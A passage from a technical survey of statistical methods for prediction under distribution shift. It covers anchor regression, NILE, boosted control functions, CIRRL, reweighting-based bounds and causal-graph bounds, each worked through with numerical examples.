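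Durand and colleagues also include ordinary partial least squares (PLS), which looks for combinations of X and of Y with the largest covariance. Its loss is minus that covariance, which is linear but can be negative. In the gene system, the covariance of X and Y after a shift of t is 4 + t², so the loss is −(4 + t²). Over all shifts with t² ≤ 5, the worst-case loss is −4, which occurs when there is no shift. The theorem's formula instead gives −9, which is the best case, so anchor-regularised PLS has only empirical support.

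The theorem does not cover canonical correlation analysis, which maximises a correlation instead of a covariance, because a correlation is not linear in the covariance matrix. In simulations with ten covariates and ten outcomes, the penalty still made canonical correlation analysis somewhat more robust, though less so than the other methods.

Durand and colleagues tested the penalty on air-quality data, predicting ten pollution measures from temperature and humidity. They trained on two seasons, tuned on a third and tested on the fourth, with the season as the anchor. They compared the penalty with methods including invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which searches for a model that is optimal in every environment.

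| Method | Mean squared error over 24 combinations | Largest error | Combinations better than least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.821 | 1.215 | – |
| Anchor regression | 0.780 | 1.215 | 16 |
| Ridge regression | 0.770 | 0.997 | 17 |
| Ridge with anchor penalty | 0.781 | 0.997 | 13 |
| PLS with anchor penalty | 0.723 | 0.993 | 22 |
| IRM | 0.685 | 0.866 | 20 |

PLS with the anchor penalty beat least squares most often, but the comparison didn't include PLS without the penalty. The advantage may therefore come from reducing the covariates to a few combinations rather than from the penalty. Adding the penalty to ridge regression raised the average error slightly and left the largest error unchanged, which is consistent with this explanation.

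### Robust forecasts of a whole distribution

Kook and colleagues predict distributions, but their theorem concerns only the mean of a residual. Henzi, Shen, Law and Bühlmann (2023), in *Invariant Probabilistic Prediction*, asked when a forecast of the whole distribution can perform equally well under every shift. They judged forecasts by proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to the true distribution. A common one is the log score, the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the observed outcome. They showed that when shifts are arbitrary, there is generally no forecast with the same expected score under all of them, in contrast to point prediction with squared error.

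The reason is that a score also depends on the spread of the outcome. Suppose Y is normal around a known mean, with variance 1 when X is low, 5 when it is medium and 9 when it is high. In one environment half the samples have low X and half have high X, and in another all have medium X. Predicting the correct mean gives an expected squared error of 5 in both environments. Forecasting the correct distribution gives an expected log score of 1.97 in the first and 2.22 in the second. Keeping the score constant requires excluding shifts that change the average logarithm of the spread, even if they leave the average variance unchanged.

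Limits on the size of the shift also have to be stricter than in the linear theory, where a bound on the mean squared shift was enough. In the gene system, the squared error of a linear predictor is a quadratic function of the shift, so such a bound also limits the expected error. Suppose instead that the forecast is normal with a standard deviation of e^(0.1X), because the analyst has estimated a slight dependence of the spread on X where there is none. After a shift of −t, the log score contains a term that grows like e^(0.2t). If this shift occurs with probability 5/t², the mean squared shift stays at 5, but the contribution to the expected score grows without limit as t increases.

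Henzi and colleagues therefore restrict the shifts and the choice of scoring rule. They work out the restrictions for a normal linear model in which the spread depends on the covariates. Their method, IPP, penalises differences between the average scores in the training environments, and they prove its parameter estimates are consistent. They prove invariance under extra assumptions, but do not give a bounded robustness set like that of anchor regression. They test the method on simulated and single-cell data.

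## What a guarantee for nonlinear models requires

Guarantees for linear models can extend beyond the training shifts because the effect of a small shift determines the effect of a large one. A nonlinear model needs another assumption to connect the two.

### The causal function and the best predictor

Christiansen and colleagues work out in general terms what such an assumption has to achieve. Their model is

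- X = g(A) + ξ_X
- Y = f(X) + ξ_Y

The functions f and g may be nonlinear, and the causal function f replaces the causal coefficients. The noise terms ξ_X and ξ_Y have mean zero and are independent of the anchors A, but both may depend on the hidden confounder H. In the gene system, f(x) = x and ξ_Y = 2H + ε_Y, which has variance 5. If Y influences some covariates, substituting the equation for Y into their equations puts the system in this form.

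After an intervention on X or A, a predictor p has the expected squared error

E[(f(X) − p(X))²] + E[ξ_Y²] + 2 E[ξ_Y (f(X) − p(X))]

For the causal function, only the middle term remains. Another predictor can do better only if the last term is negative, which happens when the predictor uses X to predict the confounder H. For the slope 9/7 and a shift of √5, the three terms are 0.57, 5 and −1.14, which add up to the 4.43 found earlier. If an intervention makes X independent of H, the last term is zero and no predictor beats the causal function.

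The best predictor also cannot be very far from the causal function. Let D be the root-mean-square distance between f(X) and p(X) after an intervention, and σ² the variance of ξ_Y. The last term is at least −2σD, so the error of p is at least D² + σ² − 2σD. The causal function has error σ² under every intervention, so any predictor with worst-case risk no larger than σ² must satisfy D ≤ 2σ. In the gene system with shifts up to τ, this gives (b − 1)² ≤ 20/(τ² + 2), so b must approach 1 as τ grows.

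### What the training data must determine

A best predictor is of little use if we cannot identify it from the data. Christiansen and colleagues say that a problem admits distribution generalisation if a single predictor has nearly the lowest possible worst-case risk in every model that fits the training distribution.

Some interventions rule this out even in a linear system whose causal slope is known. Suppose an intervention sets X equal to H. In the gene system, Y is then 3X + ε_Y, and the best slope is 3. Now consider a second system in which H has variance 100 and a tenth of its former effects:

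- X = A + 0.1H + ε_X
- Y = X + 0.2H + ε_Y

The distribution of A, X and Y is the same as before, but after the intervention, Y equals 1.2X + ε_Y. The slope 3 has an error of 1 in the first system and 325 in the second, while the causal slope has an error of 5 in both. The error of the slope 3 grows without limit as H becomes more variable, and by the theorem, the same can happen to every slope except the causal one.

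Christiansen and colleagues therefore allow two kinds of intervention set. In the first, H influences X exactly as it did in training, as under a shift. In the second, at least one intervention removes the influence of H on X. For both kinds, generalisation is possible with a nonlinear f if the data determine f over the training range of X and the interventions keep X inside that range.

When the interventions are shifts, an analyst who knows f can compute ξ_Y = Y − f(X) for every training sample, and can compute ξ_X by subtracting from X its mean given the anchors. This gives her the joint distribution of the two noise terms. She can then add any shift to X, generate the resulting outcomes and look for the predictor with the smallest worst-case error. Confounding does not prevent this, because she has measured its effect on both variables.

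Determining f normally requires valid instruments or strong assumptions about the noise. Anchor regression finds the minimax solution for bounded shifts without either, even when many causal coefficients fit the data, but only because f and g are both linear.

### Two functions that agree on the training range

A disturbance that moves X outside its training range is harder to handle. Suppose H, ε_X and ε_Y in the gene system are uniform between −1 and 1, so X lies between −3 and 3 in training. The noise 2H + ε_Y has variance 5/3. Suppose also that the analyst knows f(x) = x everywhere in this range.

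Two causal functions fit this knowledge equally well. One is the straight line, f(x) = x for all x. The other follows the line up to 3 and stays at 3 above that, as it would if the regulated gene could not become more active. The table shows the results of predicting with the straight line when an experimenter fixes X at a given value.

| Value of X | Straight line | Function that levels off | Error if the line is true | Error if the other function is true |
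|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 5.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 1.67 | 26.67 |

More training data would not help, since both functions produce the same data. Other candidates for f give even larger errors. If f has slope s for X above 3, the straight line's error at X = 5 is 1.67 + 4(1 − s)², which is 401.67 for s = −9. The error has no upper limit, even though the disturbance took X only 2 units beyond the training range. Christiansen and colleagues prove that this holds for every predictor when f can be any continuous function, so a bound on the disturbance alone does not bound the error.

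The remedy is to restrict f to a class in which any two functions that agree on the training range agree everywhere. Linear functions have this property. Polynomials of a fixed degree also have it, but small errors in estimating them can grow quickly outside the range. An error of 0.01 in the coefficient of x³ changes the prediction by 0.27 at x = 3 and by 5.12 at x = 8.

The guarantee is weaker if the analyst knows only that the slope of f never exceeds K in absolute value and that interventions move X at most δ outside the training range. If all the interventions remove the confounding, any function that matches f inside the range and obeys the same slope limit comes within 4δ²K² of the best worst-case risk. For K = 1 and δ = 2, f(5) can be anything from 1 to 5. The straight line predicts 5, so its squared deviation from f can reach 16, which equals the bound. Predicting 3, the value of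 f at the edge of the range, limits the squared deviation to 4. Decision trees also predict a roughly constant value outside their training range, and a slope limit offers some justification for doing so.

The corresponding bound for shifts that preserve the confounding is 12δ²K² + 32δKσ. Here it is about 131, while the noise variance is 1.67, so the bound is too loose to help choose between models.

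### When the anchor leaves its range

Even when f is linear, the problem remains if the anchors act on X in an unknown way. Let X = g(A) + H + ε_X, where A is the dose of a drug, and suppose the training doses lie between 0 and 1 but the next laboratory uses a dose of 2. If g is linear, the analyst can calculate the shift. If g is known only to be continuous, g(2) could be any number. The error of a slope b contains the term (1 − b)² g(2)², so only the causal slope, b = 1, keeps the error bounded for every possible g(2).

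The same difficulty arises with environment labels. A hospital absent from the training data may shift the covariates by any amount, and its label does not indicate how much. An analyst can still state a bound on the shift in X, as anchor regression does, but cannot translate it into a range of doses without knowing g. Christiansen and colleagues conclude that anchor regression cannot be expected to work in nonlinear models without strong restrictions on g.

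### NILE and straight lines outside the range

Christiansen and colleagues base their estimator, NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator), on one such restriction. They assume that f is a smooth curve inside the training range and continues outside it as a straight line that matches the curve's value and slope at the edge.

Inside the range, NILE represents f by a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short cubic pieces. It chooses the spline's coefficients by minimising

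sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared projected residuals + penalty on curvature

The first two terms are the anchor objective with λ = γ − 1, except that the projection uses spline functions of the anchor. NILE chooses λ by the PULSE rule, with these functions in place of the anchor. The anchor has to take many different values, and the two batches of the gene system would be far too few to determine a curve with 50 spline coefficients.

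If at least one of the interventions removes the confounding, NILE's worst-case risk converges to the lowest possible value as the sample grows, even for interventions far outside the training range. The proof assumes that the spline can represent f exactly and that the variance of X stays bounded over the interventions.

In the example above, the function that levels off at 3 has a kink there, so NILE's assumption excludes it and leaves only the straight line. If the true function does level off, NILE's predictions have the errors shown in the last column of the table, and the analyst could not detect them from the training data.

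The simulations used 200 observations, one covariate and one anchor, and measured the worst error when an intervention fixed X at any value up to a given size. Inside the training range, an established nonparametric instrumental-variables method did slightly better than NILE. NILE did better for stronger interventions, and its advantage grew with the confounding. Without confounding, its selected λ was close to zero and it was practically the same as least squares. All the simulated functions continued as straight lines outside the training range, so these results show how NILE performs when its assumption holds. Christiansen and colleagues describe an extension to several covariates, but it requires heavy computation even for a small number of them.

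### Boosted control functions

NILE estimates the causal function, which ignores everything the covariates reveal about the confounder. Some of that information may be safe to use. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted Control Functions*, add as much of it to the causal function as the shifts leave intact. They use a simultaneous-equation model, the form in which econometricians usually write such systems:

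- X = MA + V
- Y = f(X) + U

The noise terms U and V may depend on each other, which represents hidden confounding, but they are independent of the anchors A. The anchors affect X linearly and affect Y only through X. An analyst can therefore estimate V as the residual from regressing X on A. Given X and V, the mean of Y is f(X) + c(V), where c(V) is the mean of U given V.

Econometricians call c(V) a control function. They include it to get an unbiased estimate of f and then usually discard it, because V is unknown for new samples without anchors. Some combinations of the covariates, however, never shift. If the columns of a matrix R span all directions perpendicular to the columns of M, then RᵀX = RᵀV, whatever the anchors do. The boosted control function (BCF) is

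f*(x) = f(x) + E[c(V) | RᵀX = Rᵀx]

In a nonlinear version of the earlier gene system with the marker gene X₂ = H + ε₂, the outcome is Y = f(X₁) + 2H + ε_Y for a curved f, and the anchor is normal with variance 1, like the noise terms. The batches shift only X₁, so X₂ is safe to use. The mean of 2H given X₂ is X₂, and the BCF is f(X₁) + X₂.

Its error is 3 under every shift of the first gene. The causal function f(X₁) alone has an error of 5. The best predictor on the training distribution is f(X₁) + 0.4X₁ + 0.8X₂, with an error of 2.60. This predictor's error rises to 3.88 if the anchor's standard deviation increases from 1 to 3, and to 18.44 if it increases to 10.

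With f(x) = x, the BCF gives both genes a slope of 1, as does anchor regression in the limit of large γ. So the BCF can be seen as a nonlinear version of that limit. Like the limit, it may be identifiable when the causal function is not, because it includes the second gene's whole association with Y, causal or not.

**Invariance.** The prediction error of the BCF is U − E[c(V) | RᵀV]. The anchors do not appear in this error, so its whole distribution stays the same under every shift they can cause. This is stronger than requiring the error to have mean zero in each training environment. The quadratic predictor from the previous section met that weaker requirement but failed under a larger shift. Even full independence between errors and anchors in the training data is enough only if the test data stay within the training range.

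Gnecco and colleagues prove that the BCF minimises the worst-case risk over shifts caused by the anchors. The example shows why the theorem must allow strong shifts. As the anchor's variance grows, X₁ becomes less informative about H, and the lowest error any predictor can reach rises towards 3. If the variance could never exceed 1, the least-squares predictor would be better. Because the BCF is invariant, its training error here is 0.40 higher than that of least squares, and it has no penalty weight that could reduce the difference. The theorem also needs the extrapolation assumption, that the values of f in the training range determine f elsewhere.

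**Identification.** The data must make it possible to separate f(X) from c(V). Suppose two batches shift a single gene by +10 and −10 while V stays between −2 and 2. Within each batch, X and V differ by a constant. One can therefore add kV to the control function c and subtract k(X − 10) for positive X, or k(X + 10) for negative X, from the causal function f without changing any prediction. If the batches overlap in X, this change would alter predictions, because the same value of X occurs with different values of V. For anchors with discrete levels and a linear c, one sufficient condition is that enough pairs of levels overlap to cover all shifted directions.

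The algorithm, as the preprint of *Boosted Control Functions* (2023) describes it, has three steps:

1. Regress the covariates on the anchors, with a penalty on the number of independent directions in which the anchors move them. The residuals estimate V, and the fitted matrix gives the directions that never shift.
2. Estimate f and c by a procedure called ControlTwicing. It fits Y on V, subtracts the fit from Y, fits the remainder on X, and repeats the two fits in turn. Each fit can use any regression method, such as boosted trees.
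3. Regress the estimated c(V) on the covariates in the stable directions, and add the result to the estimate of f.

If some shifts are weak in training, the algorithm's first step may misclassify a weakly shifted direction as stable, and the model would rely on it. In simulations with five shifted directions, the estimated directions converged to the true ones much more slowly when the shifts were weak.

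Another simulation used ten covariates, strong confounding and 1,000 training samples, with anchors up to ten times as variable in the test data as in the training data. The BCF's error stayed almost constant and was lower than that of the true causal function as long as some directions were stable. When shifts affected many directions, least squares did better than the BCF if the anchors didn't change, but much worse under strong shifts. However, the causal functions were decision trees, which are constant far outside the data, and the fitted forests extrapolate in the same way. The simulation therefore satisfied the extrapolation assumption by design, as with NILE.

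The housing test used 20,640 Californian neighbourhoods from the 1990 census, with the median house value as the outcome, seven covariates such as income and temperature, and latitude and longitude as anchors. The 35th parallel and the 120th meridian divided the state into regions, which gave 12 ways to train in one part and test in another. In three of these, including training in the north and testing in the south, the BCF had a lower test error than gradient boosting. In the others, the two performed similarly.

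Gradient boosting is a strong baseline. Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* that it often handles hidden-confounding shifts in tabular data better than methods designed for new distributions. The BCF's advantage over the baseline may partly come from its learning rate for f, which was set to half the baseline's to prevent overfitting. Location may affect house prices in ways that income and temperature do not capture, in which case the anchors act on Y directly and the theorem does not apply.

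The model excludes covariates that Y influences and anchors whose effects are not additive. *Boosted Control Functions* lists both cases as open problems.

### A linear system behind nonlinear measurements

NILE and the BCF guard against shifts of any size, and so they give up accuracy when shifts are mild. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, obtain a guarantee for a chosen finite size. They describe theirs as the first such guarantee for a nonlinear causal model, to their knowledge. Their method, CIRRL, assumes that the system is linear in some hidden features φ(X) of the covariates:

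(φ(X), Y) = B (φ(X), Y) + ε + δ

The function φ, which may be nonlinear, turns many measurements into a few features. The matrix B contains the effects among the features and Y. The disturbance δ differs between environments and is independent of the noise ε. One training environment has no disturbance. As in DRIG, the noise terms may be correlated, Y may influence the features, and δ may act on Y.

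Suppose that, in the version of the gene system where one batch adds noise of variance 2 to X, the detector triples its reading when X is positive. It then reports W = X below zero and W = 3X above. A shift of X by 1 now changes the reading by 1 or 3, depending on the sample, and a linear model of W has no guarantee. But the feature φ(W), which is W below zero and W/3 above, recovers X, and DRIG works on this feature as before.

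The analyst needs to know φ only up to an affine transformation, which means multiplication by an invertible matrix and addition of a constant. If she learns 2φ + 5 in the example, centring removes the constant, and for γ = 5 DRIG returns the slope 9/14 instead of 9/7, which gives the same predictions. She does not need to identify B or the causal effects. A feature such as φ³ would not be enough, because a shift in X would again have different effects on different samples.

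Sola and colleagues take conditions for this kind of identification from earlier work. One result applies when the features follow a mixture of normal distributions and the measurements are a piecewise linear function of them that almost never maps two feature values to the same measurements. Another result covers polynomial functions. CIRRL learns the features by training an autoencoder, in which one neural network compresses the measurements into a few numbers and another generates measurements from those numbers. Training favours reconstructions with the same distribution as the data. A third network pushes the features towards a normal distribution in each environment, with a mean and covariance that can differ between environments.

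The guarantee then follows because the error of a predictor that is linear in the learned features is a fixed linear function of noise and disturbance. The DRIG identity therefore holds, so the objective equals the worst-case risk over disturbances whose second-moment matrix is at most γ times the weighted average in training. In the detector example with γ = 5, these disturbances include shifts of X up to √5. For a sample at X = 0, an upward shift of this size raises the reading to 6.7, while a downward one lowers it only to −2.2.

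Second, no other function of the covariates has a smaller worst-case risk, provided that noise and disturbances have elliptical distributions and the mean disturbance affects Y only through the features. When everything is normal, the disturbance with mean zero and the largest second-moment matrix in the set makes the features and Y jointly normal, so the best predictor of Y under that disturbance is linear in the features. The same disturbance gives every linear predictor its worst-case risk, so no nonlinear predictor can have a smaller worst-case risk than the best linear one.

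This guarantee is still subject to the extrapolation result, because it assumes that the training data cover every value that a disturbance could produce. That holds in the population, since normal features have no upper or lower limit, but a real sample covers only a bounded region. Outside that region, the learned features depend on how the network extrapolates, and the guarantee fails wherever they are no longer an affine transformation of the true features. The guarantee also requires the correct number of features, which the data do not always make clear.

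In simulations with two hidden features and ten measurements, CIRRL had lower errors under new disturbances than an ordinary neural network and invariant risk minimisation. It still had lower errors when the test features followed a skewed distribution that the second step of the theory excludes. Sola and colleagues also predicted the activity of one gene from nine others, training on 11,485 undisturbed cells and ten kinds of intervention. On interventions in other genes, CIRRL generally had lower errors than the two neural networks, especially for larger γ, and its performance changed little beyond γ = 10. Neither comparison included DRIG on the original measurements, so the results do not separate the benefit of the learned features from that of the DRIG penalty.

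### Assumptions and costs compared

The table extends a list by Christiansen and colleagues to later methods. "Any size" refers only to shifts in directions that the assumptions allow.

| Method | Assumption on the outcome function | Assumption on how shifts enter | Size of shift covered | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage least squares | Linear | Through the covariates only; the anchors move them in every direction | Any size | Accuracy under mild shifts |
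| Anchor regression | Linear | Added to any equation, in directions in which the anchors acted | Up to √γ times the typical training shift | Protection against new directions and changes in variance |
| DRIG | Linear | Through the means and covariances of the noise; one environment is the least disturbed | Up to γ times the average training increase in second moments | An exact guarantee if no environment is the least disturbed |
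| NILE | Smooth, and straight outside the training range | Through X or the anchor; at least one intervention removes the confounding | Any size with bounded variance | Accuracy under mild shifts; practical use with many covariates |
| Boosted control function | Nonlinear, but its values in the training range determine the rest | Anchors add linearly to the covariates and do not act on Y directly | Any size | Accuracy under mild shifts; systems in which Y influences covariates |
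| CIRRL | Linear in hidden features | Added to the features and Y; one environment is undisturbed | Up to γ times the average training disturbance in second moments | The guarantee wherever the network recovers the features wrongly |

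## Bounds on reweighting and on changed mechanisms

Most of the guarantees so far cover disturbances that add a term to a structural equation. This describes a batch effect on a gene well, but not a hospital that starts ordering a blood test for different patients, because the order is a yes-or-no variable and the hospital has changed the rule behind it. An analyst can bound such changes by limiting how far a conditional distribution moves, how strongly the new population reweights the old one, or which mechanisms may change.

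### Changing the rule for one variable

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, take a trained model and look for the small change in the population that would most worsen its performance. The analyst first chooses a variable W whose distribution may change and the variables Z on which it depends. In the blood test example, W is whether the test is ordered, and Z might be the patient's age and disease. The distribution of W given Z must belong to an exponential family. A categorical W always meets this condition, and the condition also allows normal and Poisson variables. The distribution has a natural parameter η(Z), which is the log-odds when W is a yes-or-no variable.

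A change replaces η(Z) with η(Z) + s(Z; δ) and leaves every other conditional distribution unchanged. The analyst chooses the function s, and the vector δ sets the size and direction of the change. If Y is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, s = δ₀(1 − Y) + δ₁Y changes testing separately in each group. The parametric robustness set contains the distributions for all δ of length at most λ. Log-odds put rare and common events on a comparable scale. By contrast, raising a probability by 0.1 may be plausible if it starts at 0.6, but hardly if it starts at 0.0001.

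Near δ = 0, the expected loss is approximately

E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

where ℓ is the loss of the trained model on one observation. For the simplest change, s = δ, the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives are

g = E[Cov(ℓ, T(W) | Z)] and H = E[Cov(ℓ, uuᵀ | Z)], with u = T(W) − E[T(W) | Z]

T(W) is the sufficient statistic of the family, and it equals W when W is binary. The analyst can estimate both from training data by regressing the loss and T(W) on Z and multiplying the residuals. She needs only the model's losses, so the model can be a black box. The worst δ then maximises a quadratic function over a ball, and standard algorithms can find it quickly even when the function is not concave.

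In a simplified version of their testing example, half of the patients are sick, and the hospital tests 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. The model's only input is whether the hospital ordered a test, so it predicts a 73% chance of disease for tested patients and 27% for the others. Its squared error is 0.07 for patients who are sick and tested or healthy and untested, and 0.53 for the rest. Among the sick, the covariance between the loss and the test order is (0.07 − 0.53) × 0.197 = −0.091, where 0.197 is the variance of the order. Multiplying by the proportion of patients who are sick, one half, gives a gradient of −0.045 for δ₁. By symmetry, the gradient for δ₀ is +0.045, and both second derivatives are 0.021. Under the worst small change, the hospital therefore tests more healthy patients and fewer sick ones. With δ₀ = t and δ₁ = −t, the approximate loss is 0.197 + 0.091t + 0.021t².

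| Change in log-odds t | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Actual loss | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 0.247 | 0.247 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.303 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 0.410 | 0.462 |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 0.513 | 0.896 |

The actual loss can never exceed 0.534, but the quadratic approximation keeps growing. Here the approximation overestimates the loss, but in other problems it may underestimate it. Thams and colleagues bound its error by ½‖δ‖² times the largest change in the covariance between the loss and uuᵀ as the shift goes from 0 to δ. In the linear model of anchor regression with normal anchors, the squared error is quadratic in a shift of the anchors' mean, so the approximation is exact for shifts of any size.

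The table also shows why the set needs a bound. At t = 2 the hospital has swapped its testing rates for the two groups, and without a bound the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick patients.

An alternative is to weight each training observation by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which gives the correct loss on average. This works well for a binary variable. In a simulation of lab tests, weighting stayed accurate for large changes where the quadratic did not. For continuous variables, the weights can become extreme. When estimating the mean of a normal variable after a shift of three standard deviations, the variance of the estimate is about 300,000/n with weights and 350/n with the quadratic.

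Using weights to search for the worst δ is also unreliable. Thams and colleagues trained a classifier to predict gender from computer-generated faces and allowed 31 changes in the log-odds of attributes such as baldness and lipstick, with λ = 2. Accuracy was 91.2% before any change and averaged 87.4% under the worst change found with the quadratic. The search with weights took about 200 times as long and found a milder change, under which accuracy was 88.9% rather than the predicted 82.1%, apparently because the search settled on values of δ where the estimate was noisy. With λ = 8, the changes found with the quadratic reduced accuracy by 23% on average.

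All of this requires the analyst to observe the variables that change. In the face example, the set includes changes in how attributes relate to one another, but not a new camera that produces a different image from the same attributes. A low worst-case loss is therefore evidence of robustness only to the changes the analyst included.

### Reweighting by the predicted value

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* also works with a single training distribution, but it fits a new predictor and does not require the analyst to name a variable that changes. Suppose Y = g₀(X) + ε, where g₀ is the causal function and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). Then g₀ has the same mean squared error among samples with low predictions as among samples with high ones. To test a candidate predictor for this property, an analyst can create synthetic environments by giving more weight to samples with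 certain predicted values, and check whether the candidate's error changes.

It is enough to compare the samples whose prediction lies below a threshold with the whole data set, for every threshold. Let F = g(X) be the prediction of a candidate g and R = (Y − F)² its squared error. The penalty, named after Cramér and von Mises, is

T(g) = ∫ (E[R · 1{F ≤ s}] − E[R] P(F ≤ s))² dP_F(s)

where 1{F ≤ s} is 1 if the prediction is at most s and 0 otherwise, and P_F is the distribution of the predictions. The penalty is zero exactly when the error is the same at every predicted value. The method minimises E[R] + λT(g).

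For a fixed λ, this objective is again a worst case. Give each sample its rank u between 0 and 1 in the order of the predictions, and let the weight of a sample be 1 + h(u) minus the average of h, for a smooth function h with h(1) = 0. Then

E[R] + λT(g) = sup over h of { E_h[R] − (1/4λ) ∫ h′(u)² du }

where E_h is the expectation under the new weights. Anchor regression caps the size of the disturbance. Here every reweighting is allowed at a price, and a larger λ lowers the price.

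Suppose a predictor has an error of 1 in the lower half of its predictions and 3 in the upper half. Its average error is 2 and its penalty is 1/12, so the objective for λ = 2 is 2.17. The worst reweighting gives the lowest predictions a weight of 0.5 and the highest a weight of 1.5. This raises the upper half's share from 1/2 to 2/3 and the average error from 2 to 2.33. Subtracting the penalty on the reweighting, 0.17, gives 2.17, consistent with the identity. For λ above 4, some of the worst weights in this example would be negative, which is impossible in a real population, so the objective is only an upper bound.

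These reweightings never change the distribution of Y given all the covariates. The guarantee for finite λ therefore does not cover the shifts in the gene system, which change the distribution of the hidden gene given X. Protecting against such structural changes requires recovering g₀.

As λ grows, the method selects the function with the smallest training error among all those whose error is constant across predictions. This function is g₀ under the further condition that no function with constant error makes predictions that correlate with ε. Otherwise such a function may predict part of the noise and have a smaller error than g₀. Nobody can test the condition on a single distribution, and it fails when X and Y are jointly normal, which is a very common case. The least-squares error is then independent of X, so least squares has zero penalty and the method returns it for every λ. In the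 gene system with a normal anchor, the slope stays at 5/3. That system also violates the first assumption, because the noise 2H + ε_Y correlates with X.

The paper's linear simulation uses noise with two peaks to avoid the problem. In this simulation, Y = 2X₁ + ε_Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Least squares uses both covariates, and its error rises from 2.86 on undisturbed data to between 8.93 and 13.86 after three changes to the equation for X₂. With λ = 10⁶, the new method nearly recovers 2X₁ and has an error of about 4.0 on both the undisturbed and the changed data.

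Choosing λ is an open problem. In a nonlinear simulation with 2,000 observations, the fitted network was closest to g₀ for λ between 100 and 500 and moved away from it at larger values. The largest error under the three changes reached its minimum of 2.30 at λ = 5,000, compared with 5.01 for least squares and about 1 for g₀.

With several training environments, the analyst computes the penalty within each one and averages the results. The analyst can then replace the extra condition with the requirement that every function other than g₀ has an uneven error in at least one environment. In the linear normal case, each environment gives one equation for the coefficients, so several different environments can identify the causal function even when a single one cannot.

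One can also add the averaged penalty to the DRIG objective, which compares errors only between environments. For linear predictors and γ ≥ 1, the sum is at least as large as both the DRIG worst-case risk and the penalised pooled risk. It therefore protects against structural disturbances and, to a degree set by λ, against reweighting. The proof does not cover structural disturbances and reweighting that occur together. For a fixed γ and growing λ, the solution approaches the function with the best DRIG objective among those whose error is constant within every environment, if that function is unique.

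Whether adding DRIG to the averaged penalty helps depends on the data. In a version of the linear simulation with a weak anchor acting on X₂, the largest test error was 12.68 for DRIG, 6.56 for anchor regression and 4.11 for the averaged penalty, and adding DRIG to the penalty did not lower the error further. All methods had their settings tuned on the test distributions. On single-cell data, the combination did better than the penalty alone.

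### Bounds from a causal graph

An analyst who knows the causal graph can bound a classifier's error without assuming linearity or limiting the size of the change. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, the bound is the largest error across all causal systems that fit the graph, reproduce the training data and keep every mechanism the analyst has not marked as changeable.

In the paper's main example, Y has ten binary causes. Y is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, except that a hidden variable flips the result in 20% of cases. A covariate W almost always equals this hidden variable in training. Another covariate, Z, copies Y in 90% of cases and W in the rest. The mechanisms of W and of the ten causes may change.

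The classifier that uses the ten causes is wrong exactly when the hidden variable flips the result, so its error is always 20%. Using W as well corrects for the flips and lowers the error to 1% and 4% in the two training environments. But a new environment could make W the opposite of the hidden variable, which would raise the error to 100%. The classifier that predicts Y = Z is wrong only if Z copies W and W differs from Y, so its error is at most 10%. The range of possible errors is a single value for the first classifier and the whole interval from 0 to 100% for the second, so its width depends on how much a classifier relies on the marked mechanisms.

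For small discrete systems, a computer can find such bounds exactly. It represents each variable's mechanism as a random choice among all functions of the variable's parents. The four functions for a binary variable with one binary parent are constant 0, constant 1, copy and reverse. A confounded binary pair X → Y needs 2 × 4 = 8 probabilities per environment. The training data and the unchanged mechanisms impose linear constraints on these probabilities, so a linear program gives the largest error.

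The computation grows extremely fast because k binary parents allow 2^(2^k) functions, which is 16 for two parents and over four billion for five. For the ten causes of Y, the number has more than 300 digits. The paper therefore replaces each mechanism with a neural network. Networks for unchanged mechanisms share their weights across environments, and training increases the error while keeping the likelihood of the training data high. An algorithm called Neural-TR first separates out the parts of the system that carry over directly from some training environment and fits them once in the ordinary way, so the search covers only the remaining parts.

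The bound is guaranteed to be exact only with unlimited data and a search that reaches the global maximum. In the example, the reported worst-case errors were about 90% for the classifier that uses W and 5% for the one that uses Z, although errors of 100% and 10% are possible under the equations. A search that stops early gives a bound that is too low, which makes a classifier seem more robust than it is.

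The method alternates between two steps to find the predictor with the best bound. Neural-TR finds the worst environment for the current classifier and generates data from it. Group DRO then refits the classifier on all the data sets generated so far. The procedure stops when a new environment is hardly worse than the earlier ones.

The paper tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, classified by whether the digit is at least five. Colour matched the label in 90% of the images in one training environment and 80% in the other, and only the choice of colour could change. The worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for group DRO and 65% for invariant risk minimisation. The alternating procedure reached 25% in three rounds, the same as a classifier trained on grey images. The comparison favours the procedure because it was the only method that had the graph. Training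 the image model alone took 200 passes through the data.

### Disturbances that respond to the predictor

So far the disturbance has not depended on the predictor, but people often react to predictions about themselves. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* gives the example of an insurer who predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. A customer who wants a lower premium can install safety features or choose another colour, but only the safety features make a claim less likely.

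In the paper's game, a leader commits to a predictor f. A follower sees f and changes some covariates to suit his own objective, and the leader bears the resulting prediction error. The graph shows which covariates the follower can change, and he cannot change the equation for Y.

The leader can protect herself by using a set of covariates that is invariant under everything the follower may do, such as the direct causes of Y. The stable blanket is a larger invariant set. It contains the direct causes of Y, the effects of Y that the follower cannot influence directly or through another effect of Y that he changes, and the other direct causes of those effects.

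A linear system shows what the larger set gains:

- Y = X₁ + ε_Y
- X₂ = Y + ε₂
- X₃ = Y + ε₃

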